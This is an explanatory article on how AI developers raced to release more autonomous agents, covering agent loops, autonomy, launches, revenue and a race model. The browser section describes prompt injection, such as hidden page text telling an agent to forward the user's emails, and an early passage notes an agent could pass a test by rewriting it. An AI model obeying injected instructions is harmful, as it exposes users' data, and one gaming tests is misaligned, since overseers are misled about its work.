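# Competition among AI developers to ship more autonomous agents

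## What an autonomous agent product is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action from the result of the last, until it judges the task done. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight, whereas the agent described in Shivam's *AI in 2026* searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and completes the booking once the passenger approves. From 2024 to 2026, AI laboratories and startups competed to sell agents for software development, research, office work and personal errands. They competed on how well the agents worked and, separately, on how much the agents could do before a person had to check on them.

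### One trip round the loop

Suppose the function that applies discounts in a shop's software fails a test. Given a price of 100 and a discount of 10 per cent, it should return 90 but returns 99.9. A programmer gives an agent the goal of making the test pass.

1. The software around the model puts the goal into one long text, along with a description of the available tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command), and sends the text to the model.
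2. The model returns more text. It cannot run anything itself, so its output contains a request in a fixed format, in this case to run the tests.
3. The software reads the request, checks that its settings allow the command, runs it and captures the error message.
4. The software adds the error to the text and calls the model again. The model now requests the file that holds the function. The formula there subtracts 0.1 from the price, where it ought to subtract 10 per cent *of the price*.
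5. The model requests an edit and another run of all the tests. The first test now passes, but a different one fails: an invoice that used to come to 90 comes to −900. Someone had once worked around the faulty formula by multiplying the percentage by the price beforehand, and the workaround is now the bug. The model requests a second edit to remove it, then one more run.
6. Every test passes. The model returns a reply with no tool request in it, and the software takes this as the signal to stop.

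The agent reached the invoice, which nobody had planned for, because each model call included the result of the previous action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as the defining feature of an agent, and does not count a system without it as one. The report uses "planning" for output that would pass for planning if a human had produced it, and does not claim that the system has human-like understanding.

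A failing test is an easy case for an agent because the result of each fix is available within seconds. Reid and colleagues attribute the strength of agents in software engineering to the fact that a program can check the output, errors surface quickly, and the same signal is used to train the models. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to check the output. Even the easy case has a weakness, because the model's own output determines when the work is finished. The agent could also have made the test pass by rewriting it to expect 99.9, and the programmer would have learned of this only by reading the edit.

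### Model, harness and product

The harness is the software that assembled the text, ran the commands and called the model again. (Reid and colleagues treat the part that supplies the tools and memory separately, as a "scaffold", but "harness" usually covers both.) The model is the trained network that turns the text so far into the next piece of text. The product is what a customer signs up for, and it adds an interface, a price, connections to other services and default permissions.

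The harness gets little attention but can greatly affect an agent's performance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, the model scored 66% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a more elaborate one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, puts the lower figure at 62.7%. On either figure, the more elaborate harness added more than 30 points with no change to the model. OpenAI also credits two settings with raising the score of the earlier GPT-5.6, one that keeps the model's previous reasoning in the text and one that condenses the text as it grows long. Puzzle scores may not carry over to office work, but a comparison that names only the models still omits part of what produced their scores.

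Companies combine the three layers in different ways. Microsoft's Agent Mode for Excel and Word uses models from Anthropic, a rival of Microsoft's longtime partner OpenAI, according to iTnews' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*. Anthropic reused the architecture of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in Cowork, an agent for office work that it began selling in January 2026. It told Axios, in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), that engineers would not trust that architecture if its output needed constant cleanup. This claim helps Anthropic sell Cowork, but it can be checked. Meta sells access to its Muse Spark model separately from Muse Code, a coding agent. Its personal agent, called Muse, follows the design of an open-source agent named OpenClaw, as Khaleej Times reported in *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse'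 that can access other apps* (2026). Since November 2026, Anthropic has let customers host the agents, passwords and session records on their own machines and send only the model requests to Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

A company that trails on one layer can therefore compete on another. It can rent a better model, copy a harness, or let the product do more by itself without changing either.

### Four ways to extend autonomy

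Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. This is separate from skill, since even an unskilled agent is highly autonomous if it has all of its user's passwords and no approval checks, while a very skilled one that asks before every step is not. A developer can raise autonomy quickly by changing a setting, but increasing skill usually takes a new model or a better harness. Breaking autonomy into four parts makes products easier to compare.

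One measure of an agent's autonomy is how long it works before a person has to step in. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said that a customer had left the company's new model coding for 30 hours, compared with seven hours for an earlier model at a different client. Both figures are anecdotes from the seller, and the two jobs were different. Running time is also a poor guide to how hard the work was or whether it succeeded, which time-horizon measurements are meant to capture.

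Agents also have reach, meaning the files, programs, websites, accounts and money they can use. An extension of reach can look like a routine update. Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite, could at first only search and read. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list, under 7 July, an option for it to send email, manage calendar events and create files, once a company's administrators consent. With the option on, an agent that misreads an inbox can email the user's clients as well as waste the user's time.

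The third part is approval, meaning which actions need permission and who or what grants it. Users of Dots, OpenAI's line of personal agents, can sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take (Digital Trends, *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Duet stops for approval before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting something. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts even with permission. Other actions are reviewed by a separate piece of software, a classifier, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. In Muse, a separate "Sentinel" agent runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet (Meta, 2026). Duet and Muse can therefore take approved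 actions that no person has reviewed.

Finally, agents differ in initiation, or whether they can start work unprompted. In the mildest form, the agent runs on a schedule that the user sets. Claude Tag, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, goes further by monitoring channels in the workplace chat program Slack and acting on its own (Quartz, 2026). Duet looks through its user's connected accounts every few hours and raises whatever seems to need attention. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked* calls this a periodic review rather than continuous monitoring, so "always-on" is partly a marketing term.

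The four parts affect one another. An agent that asks a question every two minutes cannot work through the night, so a developer that wants longer runs has a reason to cut approvals. Developers also limit one part when they expand another. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, Dots do research on their own initiative when they have no assignment, but OpenAI limits their reach in that mode to reading, so they cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser.

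The main types of product differ on all four parts, though individual products vary a good deal.

| Type | Works unattended for | Can reach | Waits for approval | Starts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | One suggestion | The code around the cursor | Every suggestion | Yes, but only to suggest |
| Chatbot | One reply | The conversation, often web search | The user carries out any action | No |
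| Editor agent | Minutes, with the user nearby | A project's files and command line | Often each edit or command | No |
| Background agent | Minutes to hours | A remote machine and what the user connects to it | Mostly the finished work | Only on a schedule or trigger |
| Always-on agent | Indefinitely, between requests | Email, calendar, browser, sometimes payments | Sensitive actions | Yes |

Products also move down this table after launch, so users can end up with a far more autonomous product than the one they signed up for. Cowork began on 12 January 2026 as an agent on the user's own Mac, working with local files inside an isolated virtual machine. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February. In March it added control from a phone and then computer use, which let the agent point and click on whatever was on the screen. A version released in July ran on Anthropic's machines, so work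 continued after the user closed the laptop. By mid-September Anthropic was rolling out the same abilities to every Claude conversation, with no separate mode to choose.

### The competitors and their launches

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells Dots and the coding agent Codex. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded, makes the Claude models and sells mainly to programmers and businesses. Google makes the Gemini models and Android, the phone system through which its agents can operate other companies' apps. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and offers Muse inside WhatsApp. Microsoft sells agents within its office programs and owns GitHub, where many programmers store and review code. xAI, now also called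 SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models and a group of agents called Grok Bot. Apple controls the iPhone and its assistant Siri, and in June 2026 it introduced a long-delayed version of Siri that can act across apps.

Two smaller companies matter because they concentrated on code. The startup Cognition makes Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer, and Cursor makes a code editor built around AI models. The Chinese developer ByteDance put its Doubao agent into the operating system of a ZTE phone in December 2025. Several Chinese apps, including Alipay and Taobao, blocked or restricted it, which shows that what an agent can do also depends on other companies.

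| Date | Developer | Product | What became more autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition | Devin | Run length: takes on a whole programming task |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use (beta) | Reach: mouse, keyboard and screen |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | Reach: websites, through its own browser |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | Run length: many searches for one request |
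| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code (preview) | Reach: a programmer's files and command line |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Codex (cloud agent) | Run length: coding on a remote machine |
| May 2025 | GitHub | Copilot coding agent | Run length: assigned tasks, in the background |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Reach: browsing, research and code on one virtual computer |
| 26 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude in Chrome | Reach: the user's own browser |
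| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic | Cowork | Reach: office files on the user's computer |
| May 2026 | Google | Gemini Intelligence (announced) | Reach: tasks that span several phone apps |
| 23 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Tag | Initiation: monitors Slack channels |
| 11 August 2026 | xAI | Grok Bot (trial) | Reach: logs in to apps and operates them |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta | Muse | Run length: keeps working while the user is away |
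| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Dots | Initiation: read-only research when idle |
| 21 October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Duet (preview) | Initiation: checks accounts every few hours |

The evidence for the dates varies in quality. Anthropic's release notes give the dates for its products from August 2025 on (its blog puts Claude in Chrome a day earlier), and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) carries its own date. The other dates from July 2025 on come from press reports, including iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent With Virtual Computer and Web Access* (2025). NZ Herald's *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users' computers* dates Anthropic's first computer-use beta. Grok Bot's date is the least reliable of these press dates because it comes from a single Vietnamese article, Soha's *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026). For Devin and the five launches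 from January to May 2025, the table gives the commonly cited month, unchecked against the developers' own announcements.

"Launch" can also mean different levels of public access. Four companies launched personal agents within 71 days in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Muse opened to the general public in the United States with a free version, Dots went first to subscribers on expensive plans, Grok Bot was in trial, and Duet opened with a waiting list.

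## What a developer gains by launching first

A company that releases an agent before its rivals may earn more revenue, retain more customers, collect data for training its next model, and speed up its own research. The revenue gain is by far the best documented, largely because Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it filed to go public in October 2026.

### Revenue

Developers charge their heavier users by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. An agent calls the model in a loop, and each call includes all the text that came before. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes thirty steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. A single chat reply of one step would use 2,000 tokens, while the task would use 930,000, because the model processes the first step thirty times, the second twenty-nine times, and so on. Developers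 discount text that the model has just processed, but the task still costs far more than a chat.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage. They brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Heavier use increases this revenue, but under a flat subscription it only adds to the seller's costs. Computing and infrastructure costs equaled 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

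Anthropic has given the clearest revenue figure for a single agent. In December 2025 it said Claude Code had passed a run rate of $1 billion about six months after a release in May, as reported in vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic said its company-wide run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion by April 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

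It is hard to say how much of that growth came from Claude Code. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) relayed that Bloomberg's unnamed sources credited Claude Code, among other products, with a jump from $14 billion to $19 billion within weeks. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its clients buy, provides better evidence. In October 2026, engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

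A developer with more paying users can still earn less revenue. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), Anthropic took in about $17 billion in its latest quarter with about 40 million customers, while OpenAI took in about $10 billion with over 100 million paying users. That is roughly $425 per customer for Anthropic and $100 for OpenAI. The two companies may count customers differently, and a few very large accounts raise Anthropic's average, but the difference is consistent with Anthropic's business of selling agents to programmers by the token.

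### Customers and their data

A customer who arrives early may stay and spend more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 the year before now spend about $900, even after accounting for those who left. Over the same year, its customers worth at least $100,000 went from just over 950 to more than 11,900, according to The Indian Express. Both figures come from a boom, and neither shows how many customers are loyal and how many would readily leave for a better model.

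Developers are worth more to a company than the fees they pay, because the software they build on its agent platform is expensive to move to another. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey in which 52 of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools had made them their primary platform, compared with 17 of 45 (38%) for Anthropic's. Even with perfectly random samples, the margin of error would be about ten points either way for OpenAI's figure and fourteen for Anthropic's, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Anthropic had more paying businesses on Ramp than OpenAI by then, but those building agents appear to have been less tied to its platform.

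Use also produces data. Each session can leave a record of what the agent tried, where it failed and how the user corrected it, and in programming the tests also supply a score. There is little public evidence on how much this data improves the next model, and customers object to its collection. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reported that some objected when Anthropic told users of its Fable model that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Storing data is a milder step than training on it.

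Rivals' behaviour is a better guide to what the data is worth. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other laboratories training on Claude's responses. That would be around $2 billion of the $33 billion Anthropic earned in nine months. Some of the data advantage of being first therefore goes to whoever will pay for access.

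### Faster research inside the company

Agents can also speed up work at the company that builds them. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) takes both figures from the companies' own disclosures. Mint, citing the prospectus, reported that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and all these figures come from companies that sell agents.

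Once agents do most of the work, a developer can save the most time by reducing how long people spend deciding and checking. Suppose a ten-day project consists of eight days of coding and experiments and two days of human decisions. If agents do the eight days' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days, and human decisions take up 71% of that time. Saving one day of human time would then shorten the project by more than a third, compared with a tenth before. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, and they argue that competition makes keeping people in the process a greater disadvantage.

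The companies expect this contest to have a lasting winner, though they don't say the same about products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, and then to a possible stage called "closing the loop", when agents build and train models themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not reach that stage. That is one reader's summary of a long legal document, but it agrees with a company forecast, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that an early advantage at that stage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

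A laboratory can use its best agent for its own research without launching it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to scale back outside releases for this kind of competitive gain. The research motive gives developers a reason to build autonomous agents early, but a reason to release them early only to the extent that sales pay for the computing.

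### How long a lead lasts

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer in this position has to win its customers again about twice a year. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by late 2025, when Anthropic had 32%, but does not name who measured these shares.

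Codex started far behind Claude Code but grew quickly. When OpenAI released the first version in April 2025, Claude Code already set the standard. At the start of 2026 Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users (虎嗅网, *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道*, 2026), and in the first quarter it still had less than a quarter of Claude Code's users. OpenAI claimed more than a million developers in February (Nolan, *OpenAI launches Codex app*, 2026), but that was a monthly count, so it does not contradict these figures. On 2 June the company announced more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers who were not developers (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026).

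By mid-July OpenAI's count of Codex users was 8 million, though it by then included users of ChatGPT Work, a new agent mode for office tasks. The figure comes from social media posts by OpenAI staff, collected in 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by half.

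Reports that OpenAI was regaining ground among businesses followed in August and through the autumn. They rest mostly on Ramp's data, in which Anthropic's lead in customers narrowed by less than one percentage point before widening again. In September, 43.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. OpenAI had gained 1.12 percentage points in a month and Anthropic 0.25, which cut the gap from about 4.1 points to 3.2. Anthropic then rose to 44.8% while OpenAI's share stayed the same, which widened the gap to 4.2 points, according to a late-November account in *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors.

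OpenAI's case is somewhat better on spending. According to Ramp, business spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI in October and 0.5% at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed, with revenue rising from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a weak period for Anthropic's models just as OpenAI's improved. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code may also be nearing saturation. The October figures give this some support because spending barely grew at either company, but falling prices also held spending down.

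Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms, and its data leave out large enterprises that use other card companies. Just 1% of the businesses in the data account for 80% of spending on the two laboratories, so a few large customers could quickly and easily change the totals by moving their spending. Ramp finds that switching between models is getting easier, and businesses tell it that customers have the stronger position in contract negotiations.

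### The race to be first, as a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI and being first is worth nearly everything. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

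A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, because the gaps in capability are usually too wide for a team to close by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But the team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. No team gains by changing its safety level alone (the condition for a Nash equilibrium) when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*).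 If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

The three authors solve two more cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. Putting sample numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
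| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually raise the risk here, while less enmity or a greater weight on skill lowers it. But when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

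In the model, information about developers' capabilities never makes the race safer, which was unexpected. With full information, if the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. The runner-up does better by letting the leader win only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. The leader therefore takes the largest risks when its lead is small and visible. AI developers track one another through leaderboards, user counts and spending indexes, and in 2026 the top two were close together.

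Even so, the model fits product launches poorly. Armstrong and colleagues meant it for races with a large advantage to reaching the goal first, and the market for agents has several winners. In Ramp's September data, 55.9% of businesses paid for some AI, yet the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI total 84.4%, so at least 28.5% must have paid both. Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once, while a developer can tighten its precautions after launch and, if it loses one round, return with its next AI model, as OpenAI did with Codex.

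The model also differs from the commercial market in how it treats failure. In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it. When a commercial agent deletes a client's records, the client bears much of the loss and a rival may pick up the business. The model therefore overstates both what a developer gains by launching first and what it loses when things go wrong, and these errors have opposite effects on the predicted incentive to rush. The model fits the contest to automate AI research better, if the companies are right that an early lead there would last.

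### Launch now or wait

For a single product launch, a simpler calculation is more useful. A firm with a finished agent can release it today or test it for *w* more weeks. It does better to wait if

φ · Δp · L > w · r · λ

On the left, Δp is how much the extra testing lowers the probability of a serious incident, L is the harm such an incident would do, and φ is the share of that harm the firm itself would bear through lawsuits, refunds and lost business. On the right, r is the weekly revenue at stake and λ is the share of it that goes to a rival while the firm waits.

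In this example with invented numbers, four weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $2 billion incident by two percentage points. The firm has $20 million a week at stake and would lose a quarter of it to a rival while it tests, so waiting costs 4 × $20 million × 0.25 = $20 million. If the firm would bear all the harm (φ = 1), waiting saves it an expected 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million, so it waits. If it would bear 30% of the harm (φ = 0.3), waiting saves it an expected $12 million, so it launches.

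The agent is equally dangerous in both cases, and the expected harm from launching early is $40 million. When the developer's share of that harm, φ, is 0.3, customers and bystanders bear $28 million. The firm launches early when φ is below 0.5 and waits when it is above, so stricter liability, or anything else that makes developers pay for more of the damage, directly affects the decision. Developers do expect to pay for some of it. Mint noted that the first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in harmful ways that nobody directed, though a list of risks doesn't include an estimate of φ.

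The right-hand side assumes that lost customers come back as soon as the product is out. If they stay away for another four weeks, the cost of waiting doubles to $40 million, and even a firm that would bear all the harm has no reason to prefer waiting. Easy switching raises λ because customers leave more readily, but it also makes them easier to win back.

If a rival also waits, λ falls close to zero, and almost any reduction in risk then justifies the delay. Anthropic has taken much the same position on development as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. If it stopped alone, it would bear the full loss on the right-hand side. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress against competitors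 without similar constraints.

### The case for going second

The inequality leaves out what a firm can gain by launching later. A second mover can see which features people pay for and copy them without paying for the experiments that failed. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese developer Moonshot sells one such model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The first mover may also run short of computing power as demand grows. Claude Code was so popular in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic had frequent outages, Mint reported.

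Buyers avoid products that disappoint them. Businesses switch between laboratories as each releases a new model, according to Сизов, and Ramp's economist blamed Fable's weak reception on its price and data-storage rules. It is less clear that buyers avoid unsafe products. Mint found that Fable's guardrails put off some Claude users, which a developer could take as a reason to loosen guardrails.

Reliability is easier to sell. 虎嗅网 reports that it was an obstacle for Codex, which still made mistakes on complex tasks and faced stricter demands in heavily regulated industries, while Anthropic kept an advantage in the controls that large companies want. Weeks of testing that make an agent more reliable can bring in revenue as well as prevent harm, and a modest amount of added revenue may be enough to make waiting worthwhile. In the illustration, the firm that bears 30% of the harm would need another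 $8 million to justify waiting, which is less than 1% of a year's revenue at $20 million a week.

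## Agents that browse, research and run errands

AI developers sell three main kinds of agent to people who do not write software. Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs and websites, deep-research agents search the web and write reports, and always-on agents run errands between conversations. The products arrived in roughly that order between late 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Competitors usually followed a launch within months, and sometimes within days.

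### Computer use

Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Many websites and older office programs have no API open to outside agents, but a computer-use agent can work from what they display on screen.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on a shopping account. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the goal. The model returns an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 412 from the top, where the screenshot shows a link marked "Account". The harness performs the click, waits for the page to load and sends a new screenshot. The model then requests a click on the address field, some typing and a click on "Save", and the harness sends a new screenshot after each step. The process ends when the new address appears on the confirmation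 page.

Working from screenshots lets an agent use almost any program, but it is slow and expensive because every screenshot adds to what the model has to process. The model also gets no information between screenshots, so it can miss a warning that appears for only a second. Browser agents reduce both problems by reading a page's text directly as well as using screenshots.

Anthropic released its beta on 22 October 2024 as a tool for programmers, who had to supply the computer that Claude would control. Seven weeks later Google showed Project Mariner, an extension for its Chrome browser that only invited testers could use. OpenAI's Operator, a consumer product, followed on 23 January 2025 for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. It ran in a browser on OpenAI's machines, and the user took over to type a password.

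Operator did not last long. It could click through websites but was poor at long analysis, while OpenAI's deep-research product could analyse sources but could not log in or fill out forms. OpenAI combined the two in July 2025 as ChatGPT agent and closed the separate Operator site soon afterwards. By September 2026 the company was also selling computer use through an Agents API that lets other developers build it into their own products, as Shivam noted.

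The usual yardstick for these agents is OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs such as a spreadsheet, a browser and an image editor. After each attempt, a script inspects the computer to see whether the result is right. People who had not seen the tasks before completed about 72% of them. The developers reported these scores for their own models:

| Date | Model | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
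| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% (22.0% when allowed more steps) |
| January 2025 | The model behind Operator | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

The last three scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, so part of the rise after January 2025 may be due to the repairs. Even so, models went from scoring a fifth as high as humans to scoring slightly higher than humans in seventeen months.

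Matching people on OSWorld is a narrower achievement than it sounds. The research institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone and could use scripts for much of the work in another 30%. About a tenth of the tasks contained serious errors. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. At launch, Operator's model scored 87% on WebVoyager, a set of fairly simple tasks on live websites, and 58% on WebArena, which uses imitation websites. Google advertised Mariner with a WebVoyager score of 83.5%, and comparing that with Operator's 38.1% on OSWorld would wrongly suggest that Mariner had a huge lead.

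Scores also depend on whether unfinished work counts. If an agent gets each part of a ten-part errand right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it averages 90% with partial credit but completes the whole errand only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The completion rate matters more to a user who ends up with a flight but no hotel. The figures in the table largely count finished tasks, so they are not comparable with a partial-credit score from the benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0.

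Early trials of finished products produced weaker results than the benchmarks. In March 2026, a month after reporting that Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on the OSWorld benchmark, Anthropic let Claude operate users' own Macs. A reviewer at the Apple-focused site MacStories had mixed results, and VentureBeat reported that Claude worked about half the time in the first hands-on tests. Claude did well at finding and summarising information but badly at tasks that involved several applications. These were informal trials by a few people.

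### The browser as the product

Unlike a remote browser, which starts out logged in to no accounts, the user's own browser can give an agent access to the user's email, bank and shopping accounts. This access makes the agent more useful and more dangerous. Perplexity, a startup that sells an AI search engine, released a browser called Comet in July 2025. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome followed in August, and OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October.

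The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A page about holiday cottages might contain instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. A person would never see the text, but the model receives it in the same stream as the user's request, and nothing in the design of a language model reliably distinguishes the user's commands from the page's content.

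Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing Claude in Chrome slowly. At the start of the pilot, it reported that test attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The pilot opened with a thousand subscribers. Anthropic extended it to everyone on its most expensive individual plans in November 2025 and to all paying customers in December, before a full release in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes the company's confidence in the full release to improved defences.

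OpenAI gave Atlas's agent to paying customers at launch, while its head of security publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent lists safeguards, including confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that makes the user supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI adds that these measures do not remove every risk. The two companies described the same weakness in similar terms but decided differently how many people should have the product while the weakness remained.

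Anthropic, the slower company, still expanded what its agent could do while testing it. In November 2025 the company added scheduled browser tasks to Claude in Chrome. It also added an option to approve a whole plan once and let the agent carry it out without further questions.

### Deep research

A deep-research agent mostly reads, so it can do less damage than an agent that takes actions on websites. The fourth of the five stages in its loop distinguishes it from an ordinary search engine.

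A user might ask whether free public transport reduces car traffic. The model first writes a plan, perhaps to list cities that have tried it and compare traffic before and after. It searches and finds Tallinn, which abolished fares for residents in 2013. It reads a study of the scheme and learns that many of the new passengers used to walk. A rise in passengers therefore doesn't show that car traffic fell, so the model revises the plan and searches for figures on car journeys. When further searches find nothing more of use, it writes a report with links to its sources, whereas a search engine would only have returned a list of pages about Tallinn.

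Google released the first version from a large company, and three competitors released theirs within sixteen days of one another the following February.

| Date | Developer | Product name | Who could use it first | Score on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Google | Deep Research | Subscribers at $20 a month | None given at launch |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | Subscribers at $200 a month | 26.6% |
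| 14 February 2025 | Perplexity | Deep Research | Anyone, with a daily limit | 21.1% |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | DeepSearch | Premium+ subscribers to X | None given at launch |

Three of the four products had the same name. They also worked in much the same way, showing a list of steps and taking minutes to produce a report full of links. Google's agent showed its plan and let the user edit it before searching, while OpenAI's first asked a few clarifying questions. Anthropic and Microsoft released versions within another two months. Programmers outside the large companies had begun publishing free copies within about a day of OpenAI's launch.

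Perplexity's free version came within six points of OpenAI's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. Eleven days later, OpenAI opened deep research to its $20 subscribers, with a limit of ten reports a month. OpenAI had promised wider access from the start, so it may have planned this anyway, but a free competitor would have made the $200 price hard to defend for much longer.

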